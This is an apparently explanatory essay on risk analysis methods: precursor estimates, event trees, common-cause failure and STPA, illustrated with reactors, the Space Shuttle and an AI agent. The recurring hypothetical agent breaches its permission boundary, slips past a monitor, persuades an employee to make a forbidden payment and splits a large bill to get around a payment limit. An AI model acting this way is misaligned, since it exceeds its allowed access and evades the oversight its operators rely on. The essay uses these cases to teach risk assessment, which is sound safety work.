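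They caution that the fall indicates only a downward trend. Two years is a short period, and plants were still making the changes the NRC had ordered after Three Mile Island. The programme's methods also changed repeatedly, as analysts moved from two sets of standard trees to models of individual plants and the NRC revised the reporting rule and the screening criteria. Sattison concludes that nobody should infer an overall trend in risk from the programme's reports up to 1997.

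Between 2015 and 2024, the programme identified 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began. Two of them, both losses of outside electricity, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. The number of precursors is therefore a poor measure of total risk. If events as serious as these two occur at random twice a decade, about two-thirds of two-year periods will contain none, and the industry will look much safer in those years than it is.

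Hunter found no significant increase in precursors of any type over the decade and takes this as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. This is plausible for precursors in general, but the evidence is weak for the two that matter most. Even if the true rate of important precursors were four a decade, two or fewer would occur in about a quarter of decades. Hunter also notes 16 precursors involving emergency generators in three years, matching the highest number on record. The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026.

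### Why adding the probabilities overcounts

An obvious way to estimate the frequency of severe failures is to add up the conditional probabilities of all the precursors and divide by the years of operation. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, use this method to estimate core damage frequencies. In the AI agent example, the true frequency of severe damage is 0.002 a year, and the method gives almost four times as much:

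| Event | Frequency per year | Conditional probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempt | 9 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |
| Caught breach | 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.0016 |
| Missed breach, limited damage | 0.198 | 0.01 | 0.00198 |
| Severe damage | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Total | | | 0.0074 |

The error comes from treating successes and failures differently. Each blocked attempt adds to the total because the boundary might have failed, but the one in ten attempts that do breach it are already in the record and add to the total separately. The same double counting happens at the monitor and at the last branch.

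The size of the error depends on the barriers. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities that the boundary fails, that the monitor misses the breach, and that the damage is severe. Caught breaches make up a share q₁(1 − q₂) of all attempts, and each has a conditional probability of q₂q₃. Their contribution is therefore the true frequency multiplied by 1 − q₂, and the other branches work the same way:

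sum = true frequency × [(1 − q₁) + (1 − q₂) + (1 − q₃) + 1]

With the example's numbers, the bracket is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.99 + 1, or 3.69. Each reliable barrier increases the estimate by almost the full true frequency. A path with eight reliable barriers would therefore appear about nine times as frequent as it is, while a path with one would appear about twice as frequent. As a result, the method can rank two paths in the wrong order as well as overstate both.

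The total also depends on which events the company counts. If it raised its threshold from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, it would exclude blocked attempts and the total would fall to 0.0056, although the agent would be no safer. Likewise, a company's estimated risk would rise if it started reporting more minor events.

Wheatley and colleagues say that giving Three Mile Island a conditional probability of 1, as the NRC did, leads to overcounting because the relief valve that stuck open there might have closed. In the example, however, counting severe cases at 1 gives the correct average, and the overcount arises when the analyst adds the earlier precursors. Wheatley and colleagues also call for a stricter definition of precursors to avoid double counting.

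### Correcting the estimate

The simplest correction is to choose a single point on the path and count every event that reached it, whatever happened afterwards. For instance, the count of all breaches includes those the monitor caught and those it missed. Every choice of point gives the right average in the example, but the random error differs greatly. The last column shows the standard deviation over ten years as a percentage of the estimate, assuming events arrive independently.

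| Events counted | Expected in ten years | Conditional probability | Estimated frequency per year | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 10% |
| All breaches | 10 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 32% |
| All missed breaches | 2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 71% |
| Severe damage only | 0.02 | 1 | 0.002 | 707% |

Counting only severe damage gives an estimate of zero in 98 per cent of decades and at least 50 times the true frequency in the rest. Counting attempts gives a far more stable estimate, but it relies on assumed probabilities for all three later branches. If the true probability of the last branch is 0.1, the estimates in the first three rows will be ten times too low, and counting more attempts will not reveal the error.

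The company can reduce its reliance on assumptions by estimating each branch from both its failures and its successes. Suppose its ten-year record has 100 attempts, 10 breaches and 2 missed breaches, neither of them severe. With the Jeffreys prior for all three branches, the estimated frequency is 0.039 a year, almost 20 times too high, because two cases provide so little evidence about the last branch. With the constrained prior centred on 0.01 for that branch, the estimate falls to 0.0023 a year because that prior adds outside information.

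Several statisticians proposed formal alternatives to adding up the probabilities. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the simple sum with estimators by Vicki Bier, Abramson, and Cooke and Goossens, using US precursors from 1990 to 1993. The comparison can show how much the methods disagree in practice, but not which is most accurate, because nobody knows the true core damage frequency. The argument that the simple sum is too high is therefore purely theoretical.

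Simulation avoids this difficulty. A researcher chooses the true frequency, generates artificial precursors from it, and checks how close each estimate is to the true value. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, tested several estimators this way to find which were most suitable for practical use. Such a test can detect double counting and measure random error, as the table above does for a very simple case. But if the simulation uses the same tree to generate and analyse the precursors, it cannot measure the errors caused by a wrong tree. In a real application, those errors may matter more than the choice of estimator.

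### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

The estimates for reactors differ by a factor of almost 50:

| Basis of estimate | Reactor-years per core damage accident |
|---|---|
| WASH-1400, published in 1975 | 20,000 |
| US precursors, 1969–1979 | 435 |
| US precursors, 1980–1981 | 6,250 |
| US precursors from 1980 onwards, in Wheatley and colleagues | about 17,000 |
| Reactors with core damage worldwide, in Wheatley and colleagues | 3,000 |

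The last row is based on five reactors in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island Unit 2, Chernobyl Unit 4 and three units at Fukushima Daiichi. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 1,000. At the WASH-1400 rate, 15,000 reactor-years would produce 0.75 cases on average, and the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 900.

That calculation overstates the evidence against WASH-1400. It treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, although one tsunami caused them all. If they count as one accident, the total falls to three, and the chance of at least that many at the WASH-1400 rate is about 4 per cent. The study also covered US reactors, not Soviet ones. Wheatley and colleagues' data show one core damage accident at a US commercial plant in about 4,300 reactor-years. The chance of at least one at the WASH-1400 rate was 19 per cent,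 so the US record does not rule out that rate.

The precursor estimate for 1969 to 1979 appears to fit the record better. US reactors had run for about 860 reactor-years before 1980, so a rate of one in 435 reactor-years implies no more than about two accidents in that period, and there was one. This is weak support for the method, though, because the estimate may include Three Mile Island at a conditional probability of 1, in which case the accident used to check the estimate also helped to produce it.

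The precursors after 1980 imply about 0.2 accidents in 3,440 reactor-years, and none occurred. This is also consistent with the estimate, but there would still be a 36 per cent chance of no accident if the true rate were five times as high. Although the accident record can reveal a very large error in either method, it can't yet show whether a recent estimate is right to within a factor of five.

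In their long-term estimates, Wheatley and colleagues also assume that it is reasonable to combine reactors. They expect some critics to object that every reactor is unique, but they argue that most reactors belong to a few similar designs and face similar hazards, and that every major accident had a forerunner. These are good reasons to study precursors from other plants, but weaker reasons to use one accident rate for all of them. The figures for reactors outside the United States are rougher still, because they converted scores on an international severity scale into conditional probabilities.

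### What precursor analysis needs

Reports have to be compulsory and uniform, or the estimate will depend on who chose to report. If employees report only a quarter of caught breaches, those breaches will appear to contribute a quarter of their true risk. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes "blind spots" that leave many kinds of near miss unreported. BSEE, the regulator of US offshore oil and gas, requires less comprehensive reporting of near misses and equipment failures than some other agencies do, and considers its data insufficient for more complex risk models. Even the nuclear system has gaps, since plants do not usually have to report the failure of one part of a system if a duplicate part still works.

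Analysts also need a count of exposure, such as reactor-years, attempted tasks or tests of a barrier. If a company catches its agent in eight breaches a year, the rate of caught breaches is 4% if the agent met 200 tasks it could not complete within its permissions, but 0.04% if it met 20,000. Without this count, the company can still rank individual events by conditional probability, but it cannot estimate how often severe damage will happen or tell whether its safeguards are improving.

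The tree must already contain the path the event was following. In 1980 and 1981, about 47 per cent of the estimated core damage frequency for pressurised-water reactors, one of the two US reactor types, came from sequences that did not fit easily into the four standard trees. Analysts had to draw new trees for some events and did not quantify others. The 1990 report identified 28 precursors, but also 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or lacked sufficient information. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models, though improved, still failed to capture 30 per cent of US precursors between 2000 and 2010.

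Sattison treats an event that does not fit the risk model as a sign that the model may be inadequate. Suppose an AI agent persuades an employee to make a payment that the agent is not allowed to make. The boundary does not block the payment because the employee has permission, and the monitor detects no breach because it tracks only the agent's actions. The company's event tree has no branch for this, so the analyst has to add one before assigning the event a conditional probability.

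## Barriers that fail together and scenarios the tree leaves out

A failure probability can be correct for a barrier tested alone but wrong for the same barrier at its place in the tree. Suppose the company in the AI agent example tests its monitor with planted breaches on correctly configured systems, and the monitor misses 20 per cent of them. Suppose also that half of all boundary failures have the same cause: someone has left a new server off a list that both the boundary and the monitor use. The monitor can't see anything on that server, so it misses every one of these breaches. The chance of a miss after a breach is then:

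0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

| End state | Frequency per year if the chance of a miss is 0.2 | If it is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches the breach | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The monitor misses it, damage is limited | 0.198 | 0.594 |
| The monitor misses it, damage is severe | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Severe damage becomes three times as frequent, and missed breaches with limited damage become more common than caught ones.

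The monitor's average performance would hardly reveal the problem. The misconfiguration affects 5 per cent of out-of-scope attempts, so the monitor would miss 24 per cent of all attempts (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2). Real breaches are much better evidence. If the monitor actually missed 60 per cent of breaches, it would miss two or fewer out of ten only about 1 time in 80. The example's ten-year record would therefore be strong evidence against a shared cause this large, but a company with a new agent has no such record.

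Dependence also changes which repair is worth making. If the barriers fail independently, a monitor that misses 2 per cent of breaches instead of 20 per cent cuts the frequency of severe damage tenfold. With the shared misconfiguration, the same improvement cuts it by only 15 per cent, from 0.006 to 0.0051 a year. Fixing the server list instead would cut it to about 0.001 a year.

### The beta-factor model

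Common-cause failure is the failure of several barriers for one shared reason. The beta-factor model is a simple way to include it when the barriers are identical. If each barrier fails with probability Q, the model assigns a share β of those failures to causes that disable every copy at once. The rest affect one copy at a time. For two barriers and a small Q:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Suppose the company installs two copies of a better monitor, each of which misses 1 per cent of breaches, and β is 0.1. If the copies failed independently, both would miss a breach with probability 0.01², or 0.0001. The model gives 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.00108, almost 11 times higher. A third copy would lower the figure only to about 0.001, because the shared causes would still disable all three.

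Analysts estimate β from records of single and multiple failures. If pairs of monitors have had 36 single failures and 2 double ones, the double failures account for 4 of 40 individual failures, so β is 0.1. With only one double failure, β would be about 0.05, and the estimated probability that both monitors fail would drop by almost half. Double failures are rare, so this branch has the same shortage of evidence as the last branch of the tree.

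One value of β cannot describe two different barriers. In the misconfiguration example, the shared cause accounts for half of the boundary's failures but only about a fifth of the monitor's. The basic model also assumes that a shared cause disables every copy, which is too pessimistic for a cause that disables two out of three. More detailed models allow for such partial failures but have more parameters to estimate.

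Common-cause failures can rank high even in a system with thousands of parts. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, describes NASA's risk assessment of the Space Shuttle. Common-cause failure of the electrical power system in orbit was the sixth-largest risk, at 1 in 5,510 flights. Common-cause failure of the auxiliary power units during re-entry was the tenth, at 1 in 7,350, up from 1 in 13,000 before analysts revised the prior and updated it with the Shuttle's own failures.

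### Bayesian networks and staged trees

An analyst can give a shared cause its own branch near the start of the tree. In the example, the branch for whether the server list was complete would come before the branch for whether the boundary worked. This is manageable for one cause, but a full tree of ten yes-or-no events has 1,023 branch points, each with its own probability.

A Bayesian network shows each event only once, with arrows from its direct causes and a table giving its probability for each combination of those causes. The misconfiguration would have one arrow to the boundary and another to the monitor. For ten events with at most two direct causes each, the tables need at most 35 numbers.

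The company can also use the network to infer likely causes from what it observes. The misconfiguration is present in 5 per cent of attempts and 50 per cent of breaches. After a missed breach, the probability that it is present is 0.5/0.6, or 83 per cent, so the company should check the server list first.

De Persis and colleagues treat a fault tree as a simple Bayesian network in which the logic gates determine every effect with certainty. Analysts can replace that certainty with probabilities when a cause only sometimes produces its effect. De Persis and colleagues also show how to learn from an accident when investigators know only part of what happened, by adding up the probabilities of every combination of unseen events that is consistent with the known ones.

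This flexibility requires estimating more probabilities. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs 8, and one with five needs 32. The small example needs five for the misconfiguration, the boundary and the monitor, where the original tree needed two. Some of the new probabilities apply only to misconfigured systems, which account for about 5 of the 100 attempts in ten years.

A staged tree can reduce the number of probabilities the analyst has to estimate. The analyst draws an ordinary event tree and groups branch points that should have the same probabilities into stages. Suppose the agent can breach the boundary with a stray password or through permissions that are too wide, and the monitor is equally likely to miss either kind of breach. Both branch points then belong to one stage, and the company can use both kinds of breach to estimate one probability. The branch point for breaches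 on an unlisted server belongs to a different stage. If everything that can happen after two branch points in a stage is also the same, the analyst can merge them, which gives a more compact diagram called a chain event graph.

Staged trees can represent a dependence that exists only in some circumstances, which a standard Bayesian network cannot show in its diagram. However, someone has to choose the stages, and putting listed and unlisted servers in the same stage removes the dependence from the calculation again. Software can search for the best grouping, but ten breaches are too few to identify the right one. Just four yes-or-no events in a fixed order allow 124,200 groupings, even if only branch points at the same level can share a stage.

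### The chance that the analysis is wrong

These diagrams can represent only the causes that somebody has thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe when a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is the probability if the report's argument is sound. For a catastrophe X:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

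If the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the total probability is just over 1 in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

Ord and his co-authors support their figure for the chance of a flaw with an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Their figure for the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is a guess. The total would be about 1 in 1,000 if a flaw made the catastrophe certain, but one in a billion if it made no difference, so the calculation leaves the true figure largely undetermined.

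"Probing the Improbable" divides possible flaws in a risk analysis into errors of theory, model and calculation. It uses the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test as an example of a model error. The bomb's designers understood the relevant physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A missing path in an event tree is the same type of error. The paper also shows how small chances of error add up, using a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. That analysis took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

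The Brookhaven case also suggests that a flawed safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the risk is high. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument relied too heavily on the Earth's survival, since nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original bound.

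One objection that Ord and his co-authors answer is that an error could just as easily mean the true probability is lower than the estimate. They agree for ordinary probabilities, but when the estimate is one in a billion, the true value can be far higher and almost no lower. In an extreme case, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. With an estimate that low, practically all the remaining risk lies in the chance that the physics is wrong.

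Independent arguments can make an analysis more reassuring, even if each one might be flawed. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider included two arguments: any black holes it produced should decay, and if they did not, any kind able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

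Ord and his co-authors also argue that their reasoning does not prohibit everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove them safe. Without a plausible mechanism for disaster, they say, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause one, so the risks cancel out. They accept that their paper could be wrong, but even someone who gives it only a 10 per cent chance of being right should raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

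These replies defend the general point well, but they don't supply the missing probability. Ord and his co-authors concede that nobody has much idea how likely a disaster is when the safety argument fails, and they want those who consider the risk acceptable to justify a low value. That seems fair for a decision about the whole Earth, but a company ranking dozens of failures still needs a value for each one.

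Possible errors in the analysis affect a ranking most when calculated frequencies are very low. Suppose the calculated frequency is 1 in 10,000 a year for path A and 1 in 100 million a year for path B. Suppose also that each analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, in which case the true frequency is 1 in 100 a year. Path A is then about 11 times as frequent as path B, instead of 10,000 times. If the analysis of path B has a 1 in 50 chance of being wrong, path B becomes more frequent than path A. The effect on the AI agent's tree is smaller. A 1 in 10 chance that severe damage is ten times as frequent as calculated would raise the estimate from 0.002 to 0.0038 a year.

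### The "other" branch

One response is to add a branch for everything the tree leaves out and estimate its probability. The physicist Richard Feynman estimated such a probability for the Shuttle's main engines while investigating the loss of Challenger in 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that the engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 failures in the first half of that time and three in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so he allowed a probability of 1 in 500 per engine per mission for surprises, then added the risk from known problems.

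In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) derive a similar allowance from the histories of rockets, reactors and other systems. They suggest an allowance about equal to the known risk for a new system built carefully from familiar technology, and about four times the known risk for new technology developed under heavy schedule pressure by managers who rank cost or schedule at least as high as safety. In extreme cases, the allowance is as much as nine times the known risk. Adding an allowance of four times the known risk would raise the AI agent's estimated frequency of severe damage from 0.002 to 0.01 a year.

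These multipliers come mostly from a few space programmes, so applying them to an AI agent is speculative. They are still better than an allowance of zero, and probably better than engineers' guesses, since people in the car-fault experiment assigned far too little to "all other problems" when branches were missing. A company with incident records can also use the Good–Turing rule, which estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If two kinds of breach occurred once each among ten breaches, the chance is about 2 in 10. The rule estimates only how often new kinds of breach appear, and these may be more or less harmful than familiar ones.

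The allowance should not shrink just because nothing has gone wrong, since a successful flight does not remove a hidden fault. Benjamin and his co-authors fit a smooth curve in which a launch vehicle's total risk halves after about 40 flights. However, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) finds that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps. It barely fell over the first 25 flights because engineers had not addressed its main causes.

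For ranking, "other" works best as a separate entry. Multiplying the frequency of every known path by five would keep the paths in the same order and wouldn't show the company where to look. An "other" entry of 0.008 a year, next to a known risk of 0.002, would suggest spending money on finding missing scenarios before improving the monitor again.

### The Space Shuttle's record

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, counts two losses, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Feynman collected risk estimates made before the Challenger loss. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* and Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary* report two later estimates.

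| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Source |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | Feynman |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | about 1 in 100 | Feynman |
| Contractor's study, just after Challenger | 1 in 78 | Los Angeles Times |
| NASA, around the time of the Columbia loss | 1 in 145 | Scientific American |
| NASA's 2009 risk assessment | 1 in 85 | Hamlin and colleagues |
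| Looking back at the first flight | 1 in 12 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| Actual record | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 | Jones |

If management's figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' figure, it would have been 39 per cent. The record therefore rules out the first estimate and fits the second, but the overall loss rate doesn't show how much the risk changed over time. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) cites a newspaper report of a NASA study that put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end.

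The retrospective estimates are also uncertain. At the rates Pearlman relays, NASA should have lost an average of 2.6 Shuttles in the first 25 flights, but it lost one. The chance of losing one or none at those rates was about 25 per cent, so the record neither contradicts nor confirms the estimates. Analysts also made the estimates knowing how both accidents had happened.

The gap between management and the engineers came mainly from branch values. Everyone knew that a solid-fuel booster could fail. Jones recounts that one early study found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for such boosters, but NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Engineers had seen hot gas eroding the rubber seals in the boosters, the fault that later destroyed Challenger. On one flight the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. Officials called this a safety factor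 of three, treating a precursor as evidence of safety. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all.

Columbia is harder to classify. Insulating foam struck the wing during launch and made a hole that let in hot gas on re-entry. Benjamin and his co-authors describe the causes of the Challenger and Columbia accidents as underappreciated, but they don't distinguish failure paths that analysts had included and underestimated from those they had left out. They estimate that just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have calculated at the time.

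Omitting launch aborts from NASA's assessment made almost no difference; when analysts added them, the total risk rose by less than 1 per cent. Omissions mattered more for reactors. Benjamin and his co-authors attribute two of the three core-melt accidents to causes that the *Reactor Safety Study* had left out. Three Mile Island involved poor control-room instruments, and Chernobyl involved harmful actions by operators. They attribute only Fukushima to a known type of risk. One such accident is consistent with the study's estimate but only weakly confirms it.

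### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that models based on chains of failures miss accidents in which every part works as designed. Suppose the AI agent may make payments of up to 100 units each and has to pay a bill of 5,000, so it makes 50 payments of 100. The boundary correctly allows each payment, and the monitor correctly reports no breach. If the bill is fraudulent, the company loses 5,000 units although no barrier has failed. The event tree leaves out this loss because it starts only when the agent meets a task it cannot complete within its permissions.

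In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to event trees and fault trees. They add that event trees need a clear triggering event, which may not exist when people gradually lose control of a system.

Leveson's alternative is system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the system as a set of controllers. Each controller gives commands to the process below it and receives feedback. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon. Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might act in that way.

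In the payments case, approving a transfer is unsafe when the day's total is already too high, but the boundary would still approve it because it receives no information about earlier transfers. The remedy is a limit on the daily total and a record of transfers that the boundary can check. Pausing the agent is also unsafe if the command comes after the money has gone, even if the pause works.

STPA depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. Carlucci and his co-authors, who apply it to AI coding agents, acknowledge that different analysts could draw different control structures and find different hazards. The method also produces no frequencies, so a company that used it to list 40 unsafe commands would still not know which to fix first.

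Defenders of event trees can reply that analysts use STPA to find ways a system could cause harm, and event trees to estimate how often a known sequence will occur. Event trees can also include events other than component failures. The volcano trees contain no engineered components, and an analyst could add a tree that starts when the agent receives a bill above its payment limit.

This is a good defence of using both methods, but much of Leveson's point still holds. Drawing the new tree is easy once someone has noticed that the agent can split a payment, but nothing in the original tree would have led anyone to look for that. The new tree also needs a probability that the agent will split the bill. The company can't get this from testing the boundary and the monitor, so it would have to give the agent large bills in a test system and see how often it splits them.

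## Turning uncertain outcomes into a ranking

An event tree gives each end state a frequency, but a company deciding which failure to address first must also consider how much each would cost. Suppose a caught breach in the AI agent example costs $0.1 million, a missed breach with limited damage costs $5 million, and severe damage costs $10 billion.

| End state | Frequency per year | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
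|---|---|---|---|
| Caught breach | 0.8 | $0.1 million | $0.08 million |
| Missed breach, limited damage | 0.198 | $5 million | $0.99 million |
| Missed breach, severe damage | 0.002 | $10 billion | $20 million |

Severe damage comes last by frequency and first by expected loss, and the whole order is reversed.

Severe damage would still rank above limited damage even if some of the tree's numbers were wrong. The two end states share every branch except the last, so an error in the boundary or monitor probability changes both by the same proportion. Severe damage would rank second only if fewer than 1 in 2,000 missed breaches caused it, instead of 1 in 100. Under the Jeffreys posterior after ten missed breaches without severe damage, the probability that the fraction is that low is about 8 per cent.

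The order also depends on whose losses count. If the company is worth $400 million, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss from severe damage is at most $0.8 million a year, which is less than its expected loss from limited damage. Customers and the public bear the rest of the $10 billion loss, and severe damage would rank first for them.

### Frequency-severity curves and measures of the tail

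A frequency-severity curve shows how often losses of at least a given size occur. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) calls it a loss exceedance curve and recommends comparing it with the risk an organisation is willing to accept. Such curves are also useful for comparing repairs. For example, the company could use them to choose between halving the monitor's misses and restricting what the agent can reach so that only 1 in 500 missed breaches does severe damage.

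| Size of loss | Frequency per year now | With a better monitor | With restricted reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $0.1 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least $5 million | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| At least $10 billion | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |

If one curve were lower at some sizes of loss and never higher, the company could choose that repair without deciding how much more a large loss matters than a small one. But the curves cross here, because the better monitor prevents more $5 million losses while restricted reach prevents more $10 billion losses. The expected loss is $5.1 million a year with restricted reach and $10.6 million with the better monitor.

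Banks often look only at the largest losses, known as the tail. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain two common measures. If a portfolio has a one-day 95 per cent value-at-risk of $1 million, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will lose no more than $1 million in a day. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss on days when losses exceed this amount.

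For the AI agent, the 99 per cent value-at-risk over a year is $10.1 million. It would be the same if severe damage cost $100 billion, because severe damage occurs in only 0.2 per cent of years. Conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of years, is about $2 billion, because severe damage occurs in about a fifth of those years. But this figure depends almost entirely on the branch with the least evidence, the chance that a missed breach does severe damage. If that chance is 0.001 instead of 0.01, conditional value-at-risk falls to about $0.2 billion.

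### When uncertainty reverses the order

Uncertainty can change a ranking even if every failure costs the same. Suppose scenario A has a median frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year and an error factor of 3, while scenario B has a median of 1 in 100,000 and an error factor of 100. If both distributions are lognormal, the means follow from the medians and error factors:

σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

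| Scenario | Median, per 10,000 years | Mean, per 10,000 years | 95th percentile, per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.25 | 3 |
| B | 0.1 | 5.0 | 10 |

A has the higher median frequency, but B has the higher mean. If the two frequencies are independent, the probability that B is more frequent than A is only about 0.21. B's mean is higher because there is a small chance that its frequency is very high. The top 5 per cent of its probability distribution accounts for 88 per cent of the mean.

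### Choosing between the mean and the median

The chance that a rare failure happens next year is almost exactly its mean frequency. If A and B do equal damage and cost the same to fix, fixing B therefore prevents four times as many failures on average. Means, unlike medians, can also be added across scenarios. A hundred scenarios like B have a combined mean of 0.05 failures a year, but adding their medians gives only 0.001.

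Supporters of the median can reply that B's mean comes from a part of the curve that nobody has observed. An expert may have supplied the median and the 95th percentile, but the analyst chose the lognormal shape beyond them. About a tenth of B's mean comes from frequencies above once a year, which even a short record without a failure would make very unlikely. If the error factor were 30 instead of 100, B's mean would fall to 0.85 per 10,000 years, below A's. Ranking by the mean can therefore move a scenario up the list simply because nobody has studied it.

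The mean is the better basis for choosing repairs because it accounts for the possibility that a failure is much more frequent than the median suggests, which is the reason to analyse rare failures. But when the mean and median differ this much, the company should check whether easily collected evidence could rule out the highest frequencies. About 200 system-years without the failure would lower B's mean to about 1.2 per 10,000 years, level with A's. Two hundred companies with similar systems could collect that record in a year.

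### Reporting an unstable order

A single numbered list doesn't show this disagreement. An analyst who has already sampled the tree to estimate its uncertainty can rank the scenarios in each draw and count how often each scenario gets each rank. Suppose there is also a scenario C, whose frequency the company knows to be 3 in 100,000 a year.

| Scenario | Probability of being first | Second | Third |
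|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| B | 21% | 14% | 65% |
| C | 2% | 64% | 34% |

B is probably the least frequent of the three, although it has the highest mean. The table should therefore appear alongside the means. Scenarios that share an uncertain branch must use the same sampled value for it, or the ranking will look less certain than it is.

Analysts can also report groups instead of a strict order, and separate two scenarios only if one leads the other in, say, 90 per cent of draws. This rule separates A from C, because A leads C in 96 per cent of draws. B can't be separated from either, because A leads it in only 79 per cent of draws and C leads it in only 65 per cent. Listing B separately as unresolved is better than forcing it into the middle.

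The report should also name the branch most likely to reorder the list and the value at which the order would change. In the AI agent example, that means telling managers that severe damage has the highest expected loss unless fewer than 1 in 2,000 missed breaches cause it. An engineer who knows what the agent can reach can challenge that statement more easily than a rank.

### Importance measures and the value of further information

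An importance measure shows how much an end state's frequency depends on one component or barrier. Risk reduction worth is the current frequency divided by what it would be if the component never failed. Risk achievement worth is what the frequency would be if the component always failed, divided by the current frequency. The table uses the boundary's fault tree, in which the boundary can fail through wide permissions or stray passwords.

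| Failure | Probability | Severe damage per year if it never happens | If it always happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions are too wide | 0.04 | 0.00125 | 0.02 |
| A stray password is within reach | 0.25 | 0.0008 | 0.0056 |
| The monitor misses the breach | 0.2 | 0 | 0.01 |

Removing stray passwords would cut the frequency of severe damage by 60 per cent, while perfect permissions would cut it by about 38 per cent, so passwords are the better target for improvement. But permissions need the most careful checking, because severe damage would become ten times as frequent if they were always too wide. These calculations change one failure at a time, so they can miss a shared cause such as the incomplete server list.

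Importance measures do not show which uncertainty is worth paying to reduce. Information has value only if it could change a decision. Suppose the chance that a missed breach does severe damage is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019. The expected loss from severe damage is then $2 million or $38 million a year, averaging $20 million. If a new control would prevent all severe damage for $10 million a year, the company should buy it.

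If the company could first learn the true probability, it would skip the control in the low case, accepting an expected loss of $2 million, and still spend $10 million in the high case. Its average cost would fall from $10 million to $6 million, so perfect information is worth $4 million a year. If the control cost only $1 million, the company would buy it in either case, so the information would be worth nothing.

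Real tests give imperfect information. Suppose the company simulates 100 missed breaches and buys the control only if at least one does severe damage. This test is worth about $1.6 million in the first year, provided the simulations resemble real breaches. More data on the boundary would be worth much less, because the company would probably buy the control whatever the data showed. The 100 recorded attempts on the boundary suggest a failure probability between about 0.06 and 0.16, and even at 0.06 the expected loss from severe damage averages about $12 million a year, which is enough to justify buying the control.

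### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

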